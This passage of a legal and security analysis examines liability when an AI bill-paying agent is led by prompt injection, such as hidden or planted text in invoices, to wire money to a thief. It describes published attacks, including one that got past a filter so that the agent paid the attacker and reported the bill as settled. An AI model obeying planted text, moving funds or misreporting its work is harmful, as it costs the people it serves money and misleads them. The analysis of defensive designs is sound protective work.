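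The same rules require businesses that send ACH payments to look for fraud, and Nacha suggests controls on changes to vendors' payment details. A deployer may be in breach if its agent accepts new details from any invoice. The rules do not cover wire transfers, so they would not have applied to the manufacturer's $180,000 payment.

### A refund from the manufacturer's own bank after all

Even if an employee at the thief's bank knew that the name and number conflicted, the manufacturer could not claim a refund from that bank under section 4A-207, according to the Seventh Circuit's 2024 decision in *Approved Mortgage Corporation v. Truist Bank*. In that case, hackers altered a mortgage lender's instructions for two wires, together worth about $550,000, before the lender passed them to the company that sent the wires. The court held that each sender in a chain of payments can seek a refund only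 from the bank it paid. Wynn would have decided *Studco* on this ground.

The rule gives the manufacturer a better claim against its own bank. If the thief's bank knew of the conflict, it never legally accepted the payment, and each bank in the chain must refund whoever paid it. The manufacturer's bank would owe the refund even though it had done nothing wrong, and would have to recover the money from the next bank. This claim does not depend on whether the manufacturer authorized the wire or whether the wire passed a security procedure. The manufacturer should include it in its first lawsuit, because a court is unlikely to hear a second one about the same wire.

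Section 4A-207 offers another way to recover from the manufacturer's bank, even if nobody knew that the name and account number on the order identified different people. A business need not pay for such an order if it proves that the account's owner was not entitled to the money, unless its bank proves that the business had notice that banks may pay by number alone. This rule, too, covers payments the business authorized. But if the business signs a single statement containing that notice, it covers every later order, and a bank with competent paperwork will have one. Citi's online agreement contains such a warning.

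Neither argument works if the name and the account number match. A thief may avoid a mismatch by registering a company under a name close to the steel vendor's and opening an account for it.

### Money the thief's bank released later

The Seventh Circuit let the lender in Approved Mortgage pursue part of its negligence claim against Truist, the payee's bank. Less than two weeks before the altered wires arrived, Truist had stopped a $116,306.51 wire to the same account because it suspected fraud. It still accepted the altered wires, then let the account's representative withdraw $546,658 in cashier's checks at a branch. The court held that Article 4A ruled out a negligence claim over accepting the wires, because it already defines a bank's duties at that stage, but that it does not cover what the bank lets a customer withdraw afterward.

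The court did not decide whether Truist owed the lender a duty of care, which may be the harder question. State courts are often reluctant to find that a bank owes a duty to people who aren't its customers. The manufacturer's case would be strongest if it had called the thief's bank while the money was still there and the bank had then let him take it. In the invoice example, the manufacturer discovered the fraud too late, so it would need to find evidence that the bank had an earlier warning, as Truist did.

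The manufacturer can also sue whoever owned the account. Section 4A-207 lets the payer recover from a person who was not entitled to the money, subject to the general law on mistaken payments. In the drafters' example, a gem merchant can keep the money from a misdirected wire if he believed it came from his buyer and handed over the gems. Someone in Taylor's position has given nothing of value, but she would argue that she passed the funds on in good faith, and she may have no money left to repay them.

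### What suppliers' contracts provide

Article 4A doesn't cover the agent's supplier, so the manufacturer's claim against the supplier begins with the contract between them. Suppliers write these contracts and put the risk of an agent's actions on the customer.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, include a section on agents that makes users responsible for what their agents do and for "transactions made on your behalf." Users must set suitable limits, review the agents' actions, monitor their own accounts and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment company. OpenAI's terms would therefore direct a customer of both OpenAI and Citi to her bank, but Citi's terms treat whatever her agent did as authorized.

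OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers, since replaced, made the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for judging whether the output was accurate and appropriate. OpenAI promised only that the service would materially match its documentation. Neither side was liable for indirect losses, and OpenAI's total liability could not exceed what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Disputes went to arbitration. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a tracking site's summary from August 2026, still describes a cap tied to twelve months and an exclusion of indirect damages.

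If the manufacturer pays its supplier $2,000 a month on similar terms, it can recover at most $24,000 of its $150,000 loss, even if it proves a breach. The supplier would argue that it owes less, because money lost to a stranger's crime is an indirect loss. The manufacturer would answer that paying the wrong account is the most direct harm a bill-paying agent can do. The manufacturer's argument seems better, but the cap would apply even if it succeeded.

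The exceptions to the cap don't help much. The 2025 agreement lifted the cap for gross negligence and willful misconduct, and ConductAtlas quotes the same exceptions from the January 2026 version. Gross negligence is far worse than an ordinary mistake. A supplier that tested its agent, added defenses and warned customers about prompt injection could probably rebut the charge, but one that sold an agent for unattended payments with no defenses might not. If OpenAI fails to provide the security measures it promised, the exclusion of indirect losses no longer applies, but the cap does. An injected invoice probably doesn't involve such a breach anyway, because nobody broke into OpenAI's systems.

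Other suppliers have similar terms. ConductAtlas quotes a clause from Cohere that limits liability to twelve months' fees and one from Anthropic that excludes consequential losses. xAI's business agreement makes the customer responsible for actions that the customer or its permitted users take in the customer's accounts. That is narrower than OpenAI's reference to all activity, and a customer could argue that an agent under a thief's influence is neither the customer nor a permitted user.

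Consumer terms offer little more protection. Loyal Agents, a research project on the duties that AI agents should owe their users, examined the terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood in April 2026. All four placed the risk of the user's actions on the user. Google limited its liability for Gemini to the greater of $200 or twelve months' fees, and xAI limited its liability for Grok to the greater of $100 or the fees paid. Under those limits, the homeowner who lost $4,000 in the roofer example would recover little from either company.

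The company that sells an accounts-payable agent often builds it on another company's model. If the manufacturer sued the model company directly, it might avoid the cap in its contract with the agent's seller. But OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires business customers to cover third-party claims related to the applications they build, so the agent's seller could still end up paying for a claim against OpenAI. OpenAI's *Plugin terms* also prohibit apps that outside developers offer through its services from starting or carrying out money transfers. A developer that ignored that restriction would struggle to hold OpenAI responsible for a stolen payment.

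These are standard forms, but a manufacturer that sends $180,000 wires may have enough bargaining power to change them. FBT Gibbons suggests that some platforms may accept a capped share of the losses from their agents' errors to win customers' trust. The manufacturer would benefit most from a higher liability cap for misdirected payments and a specific promise about how the agent treats new bank details. If the documentation stated that the agent never takes bank details from an invoice, the wire would breach even OpenAI's limited warranty.

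### Negligence and defective products

A customer with a weak contract might prefer to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. The manufacturer would argue that the supplier built the agent carelessly, and the supplier would respond that it took reasonable care.

A court may never reach that dispute because of the economic loss rule. In its simplest form, the rule prevents a person who has lost only money from suing in negligence over a failure that a contract covers. The rationale is that the parties could have divided the risk when they agreed on a price, and a tort claim would let one of them escape the bargain. California's highest court applied the rule in Sheen v. Wells Fargo (2022), refusing to let a borrower sue his bank in negligence for mishandling his requests to modify a loan. The rule may also bar the manufacturer's negligence claim, because the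 manufacturer has lost only money and signed a contract with a cap.

The rule's exceptions vary by state. Many courts allow claims against professionals such as accountants, and a buyer who was lied to can often sue for fraud. If the supplier advertised its agent as immune to prompt injection when its own tests showed otherwise, a fraud claim could succeed even if a negligence claim fails. Some states also allow a negligence claim for financial loss between parties with no contract, such as the manufacturer and the model company, if they had a special relationship. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers would deny having such a relationship with the manufacturer.

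Product liability makes a seller liable for harm from a defective product, however careful the seller was. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. But American product liability covers injury to people and damage to other property, and generally leaves purely financial loss to contract law.

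A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer, so the manufacturer would have a weak argument that the stolen $150,000 was its property and that the defective agent damaged it. In Studco, the Fourth Circuit rejected a related claim that the credit union held Studco's money as a bailee, like a warehouse that stores someone's goods. The court reasoned that ACH transfers merely change account balances and are not physical things.

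No one is publicly known to have sued an agent's supplier to recover a payment caused by prompt injection. The suits over AI agents have concerned other matters. For example, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over a shopping agent that used customers' Amazon accounts. Arbitration clauses may keep early payment disputes out of public view.

### New laws in California and Europe

Under a California law known as AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A supplier therefore can't defend itself against the manufacturer's claim by saying that the agent decided on its own to pay.

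The law has limited value to the manufacturer because it removes a defense without creating a claim. The manufacturer must still overcome the economic loss rule and the contractual cap. The law also preserves other defenses, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a case of prompt injection, the supplier can blame the thief, or the manufacturer for giving the agent a bank login and letting it work unattended, so it has little need to blame the software. The law covers users of AI as well as its developers, so it may matter more when the defendant is a deployer.

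The European Union's new Product Liability Directive looks more promising at first. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts must consider a product's cybersecurity when deciding whether it is defective. A supplier can't reduce its liability merely because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage, so it couldn't rely on the argument that the thief was to blame.

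But the directive does not cover this kind of loss. Only individuals can claim under it, which excludes the manufacturer. An individual can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of private data. According to the directive's preamble, purely economic loss alone does not create liability. A European homeowner whose agent paid $4,000 to a thief would have to rely on her country's contract or negligence law, or on payment law.

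### When the user and the deployer are different

The position changes if a bookkeeping firm runs the agent and the money comes from a client's account. The client can then rely on its contract with the firm and on agency law, because the firm, unlike its software, is a legal agent that owes the client a duty of care. In states that let clients sue professionals for financial loss, the economic loss rule may not apply.

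The firm could not easily blame its software. In California, AB 316 would prevent it from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$800. The case concerned wrong information and a small sum, but the reasoning applies readily to a business that lets its software control a client's money.

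The firm's better defense is that it took reasonable care, or that the client chose the risk. It would cite any clause in its engagement letter that limits its liability and any settings the client approved. FBT Gibbons expects courts to examine closely who designed the agent's permissions, what records each party kept and what each could reasonably have known. A firm that let one agent both change bank details and send money has a difficult case on those factors, especially if the client never knew an agent was involved.

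The client may need this claim more than the manufacturer would, because the client has a weaker argument for a refund under section 4A-203. The firm is then the most exposed party, since it could owe the client the full $150,000 and recover only a year's fees from the supplier.

Often one company both supplies a consumer's agent and runs it for her. Its terms will probably put the loss on her, but a less familiar part of Regulation E may help. A company that doesn't hold a consumer's account takes on most of a bank's duties under the regulation if it issues her an access device for the account and has no agreement with her bank about that access. If the homeowner's agent came with its own passcode for ordering payments, and its provider had no such agreement with her bank, she could argue that the provider must refund an unauthorized transfer. She would still have to show that the payment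 was unauthorized, and the same uncertainty about who initiated it would remain.

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a person undo an error made with someone else's program, but only if the program gave the person no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, someone who mistakenly orders ten lamps instead of one from a shop's automated system can cancel the order if the system had no confirmation screen. To do so, she must promptly report the mistake, return the lamps or follow reasonable instructions about them, and not have benefited from them. Sellers can't remove this right by contract.

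The right in section 10 does not fit an injected payment. The homeowner made no error while dealing with another person's program, because the mistake came from the agent working for her. Even if a court accepted that the agent's mistake was hers, section 10 would only undo her transaction with the thief. It would not require her bank or the agent's supplier to replace the money. If the parties agreed on a method of detecting errors, section 10 also lets the one who followed it cancel a transaction when the other did not. A business could use that rule against a vendor that had skipped an agreed check, but not against a thief who sent a fake invoice, because the thief never agreed to a check.

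### Whether insurance covers the loss

Insurance may be the manufacturer's most realistic source of money, but the result depends on wording that insurers wrote with people in mind. A crime policy covers theft from a business, and a cyber policy covers attacks on its computers. Either may include cover for three similar kinds of fraud:

- computer fraud, in which someone uses a computer to take the insured's money
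- funds transfer fraud, in which someone sends the bank an order that falsely appears to come from the insured
- social engineering fraud, in which someone deceives the insured's staff into paying

Social engineering cover often has a much lower limit than the other two, although it sounds like the natural fit. Some policies also require an employee to have relied on the false instruction. An AI agent is not an employee, and if no employee read the hidden text, the insurer can argue that nobody was deceived. Some insurers pay only if the business confirmed new bank details by telephone, which the manufacturer did not do.

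Businesses whose staff were deceived have therefore often claimed under computer fraud or funds transfer fraud coverage instead. Courts have reached different results, partly because the policies differ.

| Decision | How the business lost its money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apache v. Great American (Fifth Circuit, 2016) | A caller and a follow-up email changed a vendor's bank details | Not covered, because the email was only incidental to the fraud |
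| Taylor & Lieberman v. Federal (Ninth Circuit, 2017) | A firm followed fake emails from a client's account and wired the client's money | Not covered, because an email alone is not an unauthorized entry into a computer |
| Aqua Star v. Travelers (Ninth Circuit, 2018) | An employee changed a vendor's bank details after fake emails | Not covered, because an authorized person had entered the data |
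| Medidata v. Federal (Second Circuit, 2018) | Fake emails appeared to come from the company's president | Covered, because the thief had manipulated the email system |
| American Tooling v. Travelers (Sixth Circuit, 2018) | A manufacturer wired about $834,000 to a thief posing as a vendor | Covered as a direct loss from computer fraud |
| Mississippi Silicon v. AXIS (Fifth Circuit, 2021) | Employees approved payments of about $1 million to a vendor's supposed new account | Covered only up to the $100,000 limit for social engineering |

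American Tooling is the manufacturer's best precedent, since the victim was also a manufacturer that paid a familiar vendor at a new account. The claim could be stronger if an agent made the payment instead of an employee. The exclusion in Aqua Star applied to data entered by a "natural person" with authority to use the insured's computers, and software is not a natural person. In Mississippi Silicon, the larger cover applied only to transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent. The company's employees had knowingly approved the payments, whereas nobody at the manufacturer knew about the thief's account.

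Taylor & Lieberman also seems to apply differently when the fraud targets an agent. The Ninth Circuit contrasted the emails in that case with malicious code that gives instructions to a computer. Hidden text in an invoice falls between the two, because it is ordinary language written only to instruct software. The insurer would argue that nobody entered the system without authority, since the agent had permission to read the mailbox, and that the text did not directly cause the loss, since the agent decided to pay. Under American Tooling's approach, the manufacturer should win that argument. No reported decision has applied any of this policy wording to an agent that followed injected instructions.

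Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard insurance forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These should hardly affect the manufacturer, because general liability policies cover claims by others for injury and property damage, not money stolen from the insured. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion that removes cover for any use of AI from some management and professional liability policies. This exclusion could badly hurt the bookkeeping firm, which would rely on its professional liability policy if a client sued it for the $150,000.

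Some cyber insurers have instead broadened their cover. In March 2024, Coalition announced wording that extends its funds transfer cover to fraudulent instructions sent using deepfakes or other AI technology. This clearly helps a business whose employee obeys a cloned voice. It may not cover a plain invoice written to deceive the business's own AI, since the thief may not have used AI. Before giving an agent a bank login, a deployer should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers, up to its full limit, payments the agent makes because of text planted to deceive it.

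## Which agent safeguards courts would count as commercially reasonable

A business can try to prevent an injected payment inside its agent, at its bank, or both. Article 4A gives legal weight mainly to safeguards at the bank, because a security procedure exists only if the bank and its customer agreed to it. A filter that the manufacturer installs to screen invoices is therefore not a security procedure, and neither is a line in the agent's prompt telling it to ignore instructions in documents. A procedure that the bank formally offered and the customer refused can still carry legal weight, as dual control did in Choice Escrow.

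As a result, the failure of its own filter doesn't entitle the manufacturer to a refund, and the bank can't easily defend a weak login by arguing that the manufacturer should have bought a better filter. The parties can change this by contract, because the 2022 amendments allow a security procedure to place duties on the customer. The bank could make a particular filter part of the agreed procedure. If the manufacturer then switched it off, the bank could still show that it had met its own obligations.

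The deployer's own defenses matter more outside Article 4A. If a bookkeeping firm's AI agent pays a thief from a client's account, the client's negligence claim depends on whether the firm took reasonable care. A court would consider which model the firm chose and whether the program that read the invoices could also send money. These defenses also affect whether a loss occurs.

The security measures a bank can agree to include passwords and tokens, which establish who sent a payment order, and lists of approved account numbers, which test whether the customer wanted the payment. An agent compromised by prompt injection passes any check on the sender because it is the real sender.

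### How often models obey planted text

The best published results against prompt injection are now very good. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* summarizes figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. When Opus 5 was a browser agent, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who made 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

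Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 2.8%. The result is also for Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds an accounts-payable agent on the same model can't assume that its product is equally safe.

How often attacks on an agent succeed depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's February figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, where none of 200 attacks succeeded, with those for the model operating software through its screen. There, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance that at least one had succeeded by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. That model is now several versions old, but an agent that clicks through a bank's website is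 closer to the screen-based setting than to the coding one.

A convincing fake invoice is hard to defend against because invoices ordinarily request money, so a filter trained to find suspicious commands has little to detect. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an attack on an agent protected by PIGuard, a filter that screens text before the agent reads it. PIGuard removed almost all of a standard planted instruction, and the attack failed. When the attack was instead written as a bill with a notice that the payee's account had changed, PIGuard let the whole bill through, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled.

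*Render Before Reading* (2026) studies a different defense, which gives the agent an image of a document instead of its underlying text. This should remove the invisible words in the invoice example. But human testers also wrote plain invoices with the attacker's request visible at the bottom. In one test case, such an invoice fooled all four targeted models when they read text and three of the four when they saw an image. It also worked on Claude Opus 4.7, which often resisted more elaborate attacks.

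Planted text can also hide a theft among genuine instructions. In an example from *CoDeL* (2026), which trains a defense against changing attacks, the attacker leaves the real request in a rent-increase notice intact but adds a "correction" to one date. The agent updates the standing order as it should, then sends €50 to the attacker for supposed arrears. *LivePI* (2026) includes planted text that presents a small cryptocurrency transfer as urgent. Because the sums are so small, these tests are better evidence of how an attack gets through than of how often an agent would send a thief $180,000.

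A small failure rate can still matter to a business that pays many bills. Suppose the manufacturer's agent reads 10,000 invoices a year and ten of them (an invented figure) contain planted instructions. The table applies three failure rates to those ten.

| Chance that a hostile invoice succeeds | Basis | Expected fraudulent payments | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | Opus 5, one attempt, if the 15 attempts were independent | 0.01 | 1.3% |
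| 2% | Opus 5, after 15 attempts | 0.2 | 18% |
| 17.8% | Opus 4.6 operating a screen, one attempt | 1.8 | 86% |

The middle row may be the most realistic, because a thief can buy access to the same model and practice before sending anything. If each fraudulent payment costs $150,000, that row implies an expected loss of $30,000 a year. With 100 hostile invoices instead of ten, the manufacturer should expect two fraudulent payments. Losses would probably also cluster, since a text that fools one company's agent may fool every agent built on the same model.

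In a negligence case, a supplier could cite an attack success rate like 2% as evidence that it took care. But a deployer could tell from the same figure that some attacks will succeed, so it would have trouble defending a decision to rely on the model alone.

### Designs that keep the invoice from choosing the account

A safer design assumes that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and gives a fooled model no way to choose where the money goes. For the manufacturer, it could work like this:

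1. One model reads the invoice. It has no bank login and can return only a vendor number, an invoice number, an amount and a due date.
2. Ordinary code compares those values with the open purchase order.
3. The code looks up the vendor's bank account in the manufacturer's own records.
4. A payment program sends the wire to that account. It accepts vendor numbers but not account numbers.
5. Any request to change a vendor's bank details goes to an employee, who telephones the vendor.

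In the invoice example, the hidden text might still mislead the model, but the model's output would have no field for the thief's account. The $180,000 would go to the real steel vendor, which had an open order for that amount.

This design does not stop every attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one in which a user asks an agent to pay a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A planted correction gives a false total, so the agent pays the right person the wrong amount. Step 2 would catch a false total for steel, because there is a purchase order to check it against, but many companies have no purchase order for an electricity bill.

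The design also fails if the model can edit the vendor records, or if any part of the system that reads invoices holds a login that can pay any account. An agent that operates the bank's website, for example, can enter any account number it has read. To prevent this, the manufacturer needs the bank to restrict which accounts the login can pay.

Enforcing an agent's limits in code helps the manufacturer legally even if the bank never learns of the design. The manufacturer's best argument that it did not authorize the wire is that it limited its agent to accounts already on file. Code that enforces this limit is much better evidence of it than a sentence in a prompt.

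### What now counts as general use

A court judging whether a procedure was commercially reasonable must consider what similar banks and customers generally use. For online banking, the main federal source is the FFIEC's August 2021 guidance, *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*. It replaced the 2005 guidance that the First Circuit relied on in *Patco*.

The regulators' 2021 guidance is stricter than their 2005 guidance. In 2005 they let banks choose among several ways to protect high-risk transactions, including adding layers of security around a single kind of check. In 2021 they wrote that a single kind of check had proved inadequate for customers making such transactions, even with added layers. They pointed banks toward multifactor authentication, which combines at least two kinds of check, or toward controls of equal strength.

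An appendix to the guidance gives examples of further controls, including limits on the size and number of payments, dual control, alerts, logs and monitoring for unusual behavior. The guidance states that it imposes no new requirements, so a bank does not break a rule by lacking one of these controls. But a customer's expert can cite the list as evidence of what careful banks do.

Courts have given weight to such guidance. *Bank Frauds and Fallout* (2026), a note by the law firm Baird Holm, describes two cases. In All American Siding v. Bank of America (2012), a Texas appeals court accepted a procedure that used an ID, a passcode and a digital certificate. The court relied on the account agreement and the bank's sworn statement that it followed FFIEC guidance. In Precision Computer Services v. Newtown Savings Bank (2021), a Connecticut court wrote that fair dealing requires multifactor authentication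 for most commercial customers.

The FFIEC's guidance expressly sets no requirements and tells banks to assess their own risks. Baird Holm therefore overstates the guidance when it concludes that the FFIEC requires multifactor authentication and lets banks rely on it as commercially reasonable. Multifactor authentication also doesn't fit AI agents well, since an agent that pays unattended has to hold every factor itself.

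Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules, phased in between March and June 2026, add a newer benchmark for ACH payments. They cover payments made under "false pretenses", including those induced by misrepresenting who owns the receiving account. An injected invoice appears to fit, because the thief presents his own account as the vendor's and the definition doesn't require him to deceive a human.

Nacha's rules require procedures "reasonably intended to identify" suspect payments, which is not the Article 4A standard. An earlier version used the phrase "commercially reasonable", but Nacha dropped it. Each bank and business must base its procedures on risk and review them at least once a year. A business may do less for payments it considers low-risk, but it can't use the risk-based approach to justify no monitoring at all. Nacha also confirms that nobody has to screen each payment individually.

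A bank may take its customer's own security checks into account if its reliance on them is reasonable and clear, for example because a contract assigns the checks to the customer and the bank oversees them. The manufacturer deploying the agent could agree to verify new vendor accounts, and the bank could then design its own monitoring around that promise.

Fidelity Bank's *Nacha Fraud Monitoring Phase 2* (2026) tells business customers that they must validate payment instructions and have strong procedures for changes to account information. UniBank's *2026 Nacha Rule Changes* recommends dual control where appropriate. These notices go further than Nacha's ACH rules, which prescribe no particular method, but they help show what banks expect of customers. In a dispute over the manufacturer's wire, the ACH rules would be evidence only by analogy.

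There is much less official guidance on AI agents. In April, *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) from the OCC, the federal agency that supervises national banks, announced new guidance on managing model risk. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, and the agencies issuing it said they planned to ask for public comment on both. Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still confront the risks while regulators wait for the technology to settle.

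On November 4 the OCC gave its examiners a framework that does cover agents, under "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI. OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential harm from a failure grows. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. That reasoning supports stronger checks on an accounts-payable agent, however reliable its model is.

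But the framework mainly concerns agents that banks use themselves. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) covers the customer side only briefly, in a passage on outside agents that interact through a bank's channels, and notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to take a stricter approach than the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

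A customer therefore can't yet point to an official standard for verifying payments from its own agent, or easily prove an industry custom. Pape (2026) reported in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two industry leaders said at a June conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. This helps banks on the question of general use. But several of the largest banks responded to the uncertainty by refusing outside agents altogether, so a smaller bank that knowingly accepted an outside agent with only a login could hardly claim to be following its peers.

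### A separate credential for the agent

The agent in the invoice example had its own login, which did not stop the wire. A separate login still lets the bank give the agent narrower powers than the treasurer has, and it lets either side cut off the agent without locking out the staff. It also removes doubt about who or what sent an order.

The 2021 FFIEC guidance discusses a similar case, in which companies access accounts with the customer's permission. Some store the customer's password, while others use credentials the bank issues to them. FFIEC suggests that a bank compare its controls on this access with its controls on customers who sign in directly. Controls on agents may be weaker by that comparison. For example, one tool on the guidance's list recognizes customers by their typing, taps and swipes, which it cannot do when software sends orders directly.

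A court would probably accept a separate multifactor credential as a good check on the sender. It is doubtful that the credential is enough by itself if the bank knows that an agent will pay large sums to new accounts without review. Issuing the credential also proves what the bank knew, so a bank that issues one should add at least one check on the payment order.

### Spending limits

A limit of $100,000 per payment would have stopped the thief's $180,000 wire, but also the genuine bill for the same amount. A limit high enough for the manufacturer's normal steel purchases would have let both through. Limits work better against repeated theft. A daily limit of $200,000 would allow the first $180,000 wire but block a second that day.

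Thieves can also avoid a payment limit by asking for less. The €50 transfer in *CoDeL* would fall below almost any limit, and Zscaler's researcher suspected that real attackers were already keeping their requests small for this reason.

Banks have long offered limits, and the federal guidance includes them, so a customer would have little trouble proving general use. But a limit does not verify who sent an order or whether the customer wanted it, and the courts in Patco and Choice Escrow differed on whether a limit counts as a security procedure. The manufacturer can avoid that question by giving its bank the limit as a written restriction on its payment orders.

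### A list of approved accounts

A list of approved payees at the bank would have stopped the wire if it had included account numbers as well as names. The thief kept the steel vendor's name, so a list of names alone would have let the order through.

A list of approved beneficiaries is probably the strongest safeguard for the manufacturer, in law as well as in practice. Article 4A's drafters used such a list as an example of a restriction that a bank must obey. The bank only has to compare two numbers, not judge whether an order looks suspicious. The check doesn't depend on the agent, so it isn't affected by any text the agent has read.

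The weak point is the process for adding an account. If the agent's login can edit the list, a thief can use the hidden text to direct the agent to add the thief's account and then pay it. The federal guidance mentions restrictions on which devices may add payment recipients, and a bank could similarly let only a named employee change the list. The list also can't stop the agent from overpaying a legitimate vendor.

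There is little public evidence of how many businesses use approved-account lists for wires, but the guidance mentions positive pay, an established service in which a bank compares the checks it receives with a list of those the customer issued. A court could see an approved-account list as the same precaution applied to wires. Such a list would suit the manufacturer, which pays the same vendors for years, much better than it would have suited Choice Escrow, whose wires had no regular pattern of recipients. A bank that offered the manufacturer a list and obtained an informed, written refusal would have a strong case under the rule on declined procedures.

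### A call to a known number

One call to the steel vendor, using a number on file before the invoice arrived, would have exposed the fraud. The agent should not make the call or record its result, because the hidden text could give it a false number or cause it to mark the check as complete.

A call from the bank to the manufacturer is less reliable. An employee who knows that the company has a $180,000 steel order may confirm the wire without checking the account number. The call would catch the fraud only if the bank read out the new account number and the employee compared it with the vendor's file. Even that check fails if the agent has already updated the file from the invoice.

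Callbacks are among the statute's examples of security procedures, so a written agreement to make them should easily qualify. Which side has to call matters more, because a bank that skips a call it promised can't treat the order as verified, but it has still met its obligations if the manufacturer's agent skips a call that the manufacturer promised.

Nacha's suggested controls on vendor payment instructions and banks' notices to customers are good evidence that businesses should verify changed bank details. There is less evidence that banks generally verify those changes for them. The federal guidance recommends a callback to a known number when someone resets a credential, but not when a payee's account changes. A court would therefore be more likely to enforce an agreed callback requirement than to find a bank's procedure unreasonable because it lacked one.

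### Human approval above a threshold

Dual control has the best record in court because it was decisive in Choice Escrow. Banks can also easily show that it is in general use. The federal guidance describes it as requiring more than one employee to authorize certain transactions. A bank that lets a second AI agent act as the approver may have trouble meeting that description.

In the invoice example, a $50,000 threshold would have required a person to review the wire before the bank released it. The review would have stopped the fraud only if the approver could see that the account was new.

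A thief can also avoid a threshold based only on size by asking for less. It would be better to require approval for any payment to a new account and for large payments to known ones. This need not create much work. If 1% of the manufacturer's 10,000 invoices involved a new account, an employee would review about two of these a week.

The OCC framework, as Morrison Foerster describes it, distinguishes approval before an action from monitoring by someone who has the practical ability to intervene. Monitoring works poorly for wires, because an employee who notices the payment a minute later may be unable to get the money back. A court that followed Choice Escrow's reasoning should give monitoring much less weight than approval in advance.

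### Monitoring for the agent's own pattern

Monitoring estimates whether an order looks unusual for the customer, but it doesn't verify the order. The manufacturer's single wire looked fairly normal apart from its destination. Software that treated a new account for an existing vendor as a serious warning might have held the wire.

Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, tested a monitoring system designed for agents. It combined a customer's spending history with information about the agent, including its identity, spending limit and permitted scope, and then approved, rejected or referred each payment for review. The system caught every simulated payment outside an agent's scope, as expected, because code can compare a payment with a stated limit. But it caught only 72.27% of the cases in which someone had manipulated or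 taken over a legitimate agent, which are the cases closest to an injected payment.

The test used synthetic transactions and invented attacks, so the rates at a real bank could be quite different. Adding the customer's history raised the system's F1 score, a combined measure of missed fraud and false alarms on which 100% is perfect, from 52.12% to 67.49%. Adding information about the agent raised it only to 69.46%. A court may still find this comparison useful, because a bank with years of a customer's payment records may be able to do much of this monitoring without special technology for agents.

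After Hegira, a customer that never agreed on monitoring with its bank has a stronger case if it argues, as in Patco, that the agreed login was inadequate without monitoring. That argument needs proof of what similar banks do, which was missing in Experi-Metal and Choice Escrow. Customers now have better evidence because the 2021 guidance lists monitoring for changes in a customer's behavior and in the pace of payments, and the ACH rules require some form of fraud monitoring.

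Neither source requires a bank to stop a payment before it goes out. Nacha acknowledges that checking payments before processing gives the best chance of preventing fraud, but it leaves the timing to the bank. A bank could comply with the ACH rules by reviewing an agent's payments the next morning. If a customer wants its bank to hold suspicious orders, their agreement should require this and specify the conditions.

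### Payee-name checks

If the thief's account was in another name, comparing that name with the one on the wire would have revealed the mismatch. The manufacturer's bank can't do this alone, because it doesn't know who owns an account at another bank. It needs to check with that bank or a shared database before it sends the money.

A name check compares the payee's name in the payment order with the name on the receiving account, which hidden text in an invoice can't change. But a thief can register a company with a name close to the vendor's. The check can also produce too many warnings to be useful, as it did at the credit union in Studco.

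In the United States, Article 4A generally lets the payee's bank rely on the account number alone, so a court would probably not find the manufacturer's bank unreasonable for failing to check that the payee's name matches the number. That would change if the manufacturer's bank offered name checks to similar customers or had promised them in the account agreement.

### Signed logs

Evidence from a log could determine who pays for the wire, although the log would not have stopped it. The manufacturer has to prove how the fraud happened if it relies on section 4A-203, and it needs much the same evidence against its supplier or insurer. A useful log would preserve the original invoice file, the text the agent extracted from it, the agent's instructions at the time and the order it sent. A digital signature on each entry would show whether anyone had altered it later.

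The federal guidance recommends logs that help reconstruct events. It adds that a bank's own most powerful users should not be able to change or delete the records of their activity. The same should apply to an agent that can make payments, because an attacker could otherwise plant text instructing it to erase the evidence.

A signed mandate can be part of a security procedure if the bank agrees to check it before paying. A log is not a security procedure because it records a payment order without verifying it.

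### How the safeguards compare

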